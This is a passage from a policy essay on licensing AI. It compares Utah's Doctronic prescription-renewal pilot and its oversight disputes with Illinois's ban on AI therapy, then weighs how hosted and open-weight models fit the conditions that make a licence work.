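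Responsibility is clearer than in most uses of AI. A licensed doctor's name is on each prescription, the company must carry malpractice insurance or self-insure, and patients can still sue. A severe adverse event must be reported to the state within 24 hours and returns the system to full review by doctors.

Utah can waive only its own rules, and Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot still raises federal questions, such as whether the app is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission.

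### A request to suspend the pilot

Utah has already faced pressure to use its power to withdraw permission. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for Doctronic's immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board objected that the state had gone ahead without consulting it, and warned that patients who keep refilling drugs without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

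The state refused, and officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the pilot already met the normal standard of care because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. This is a good answer for the first phase, but not for the later ones, when the AI will act before a doctor reviews the renewal.

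The board did gain some influence, and now has a working group that meets the AI office to discuss proposals. The state has also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list and changed the test for leaving the first phase from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 for each group of drugs, so a good record with blood-pressure pills can't qualify a riskier group for the next phase. The office appears not to have revoked any agreement so far, which leaves its willingness to do so untested.

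### Illinois keeps therapy for people

Illinois took nearly the opposite approach to therapy. *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since August 2025, prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it, and provides no way for an AI product to qualify.

Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but may not let it talk to clients therapeutically or make treatment decisions. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. The law also forbids therapists to let AI "detect emotions or mental states", which seems to rule out a tool that flags signs of depression in a transcript for the therapist to consider. Religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy are exempt.

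*Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (Axios, 2025) reported that the therapy app Ash immediately stopped people in Illinois from setting up a profile. Other companies made no changes while they waited for more clarity, according to Fortune (2025). Earkick used to describe its chatbot as an "empathetic AI counselor" but now calls it a "chatbot for self care", Newsday reported. Relabeling a product may bring it closer to the self-help exemption without changing its responses to distressed users.

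The maximum fine is $10,000 per violation. In IGPA's *Q&A with Sara Gerke on Illinois being first state to ban AI*, Gerke doubts that this will deter companies and notes that patients can still have similar conversations with ChatGPT. The act doesn't define what counts as one violation. For a service with 5,000 Illinois users, the maximum would be $10,000 if the whole service were one violation, or $50 million if each user were a separate one.

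Illinois does not appear to have announced a fine under the act, and nobody appears to have published a study of whether its residents are safer or simply have less help. According to Quartz (2026), Utah lets therapy chatbots operate if they disclose that they are software and protect users' private information. Comparing the two states could be informative, but it would require measuring what people in Illinois used instead of therapy chatbots. If most of them moved from a specialised app to a general chatbot, the law may have left them with a product that was not designed for distressed people.

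### When a licence can work

The precedents suggest that licensing works only if there are few points of supply to watch, someone is liable for harm, and the authority can trace the product, inspect what licence-holders do, and revoke their permission in practice. Hosted models and open weights differ on nearly all of these five conditions.

| Condition | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
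| Few points of supply | Yes for one model, though rivals may offer substitutes | Only before release |
| Traceable product | The provider can log requests, but resellers hide the user | No record of who runs a copy |
| Inspection | Possible, with access to the provider's tests and logs | Anyone can test the model, but not see how others use it |
| Liability | A known company with assets | Clear only where an identifiable business uses the model |
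| Revocation | The provider can cut off a user or the whole service | Impossible for copies already downloaded |

Inspection is harder for AI than for a drug, even when the model is hosted, because a provider can update a model overnight, while an approved pill keeps the same contents. A licence therefore has to name a model version or specify which changes require a new test. For example, if Legion replaced its model after the 1,250 case reviews, those reviews would be poor evidence about the new model.

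Open weights make one part of inspection easier, because a regulator can examine the file without the developer's cooperation and be certain that it won't change. A government could also require a licence before publication, while there is still a single supplier, but afterwards it can license only the businesses that use the model. A Utah clinic could run an open-weight model on its own computers and still keep logs, carry insurance and lose its permission if patients were harmed. But the licence would cover only the clinic's service, not someone running the same file at home.

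Utah's pilots are a better guide to licensing AI doctors, whose mistakes mainly harm their own patients, than to licensing models whose worst users set out to harm other people. Most acne patients want a safe prescription, and if a cream burns someone's face, the patient has good reason to report it. But someone who makes methamphetamine or breaks into computers wants what the licence is meant to prevent, and the victims may never learn which tool was involved.
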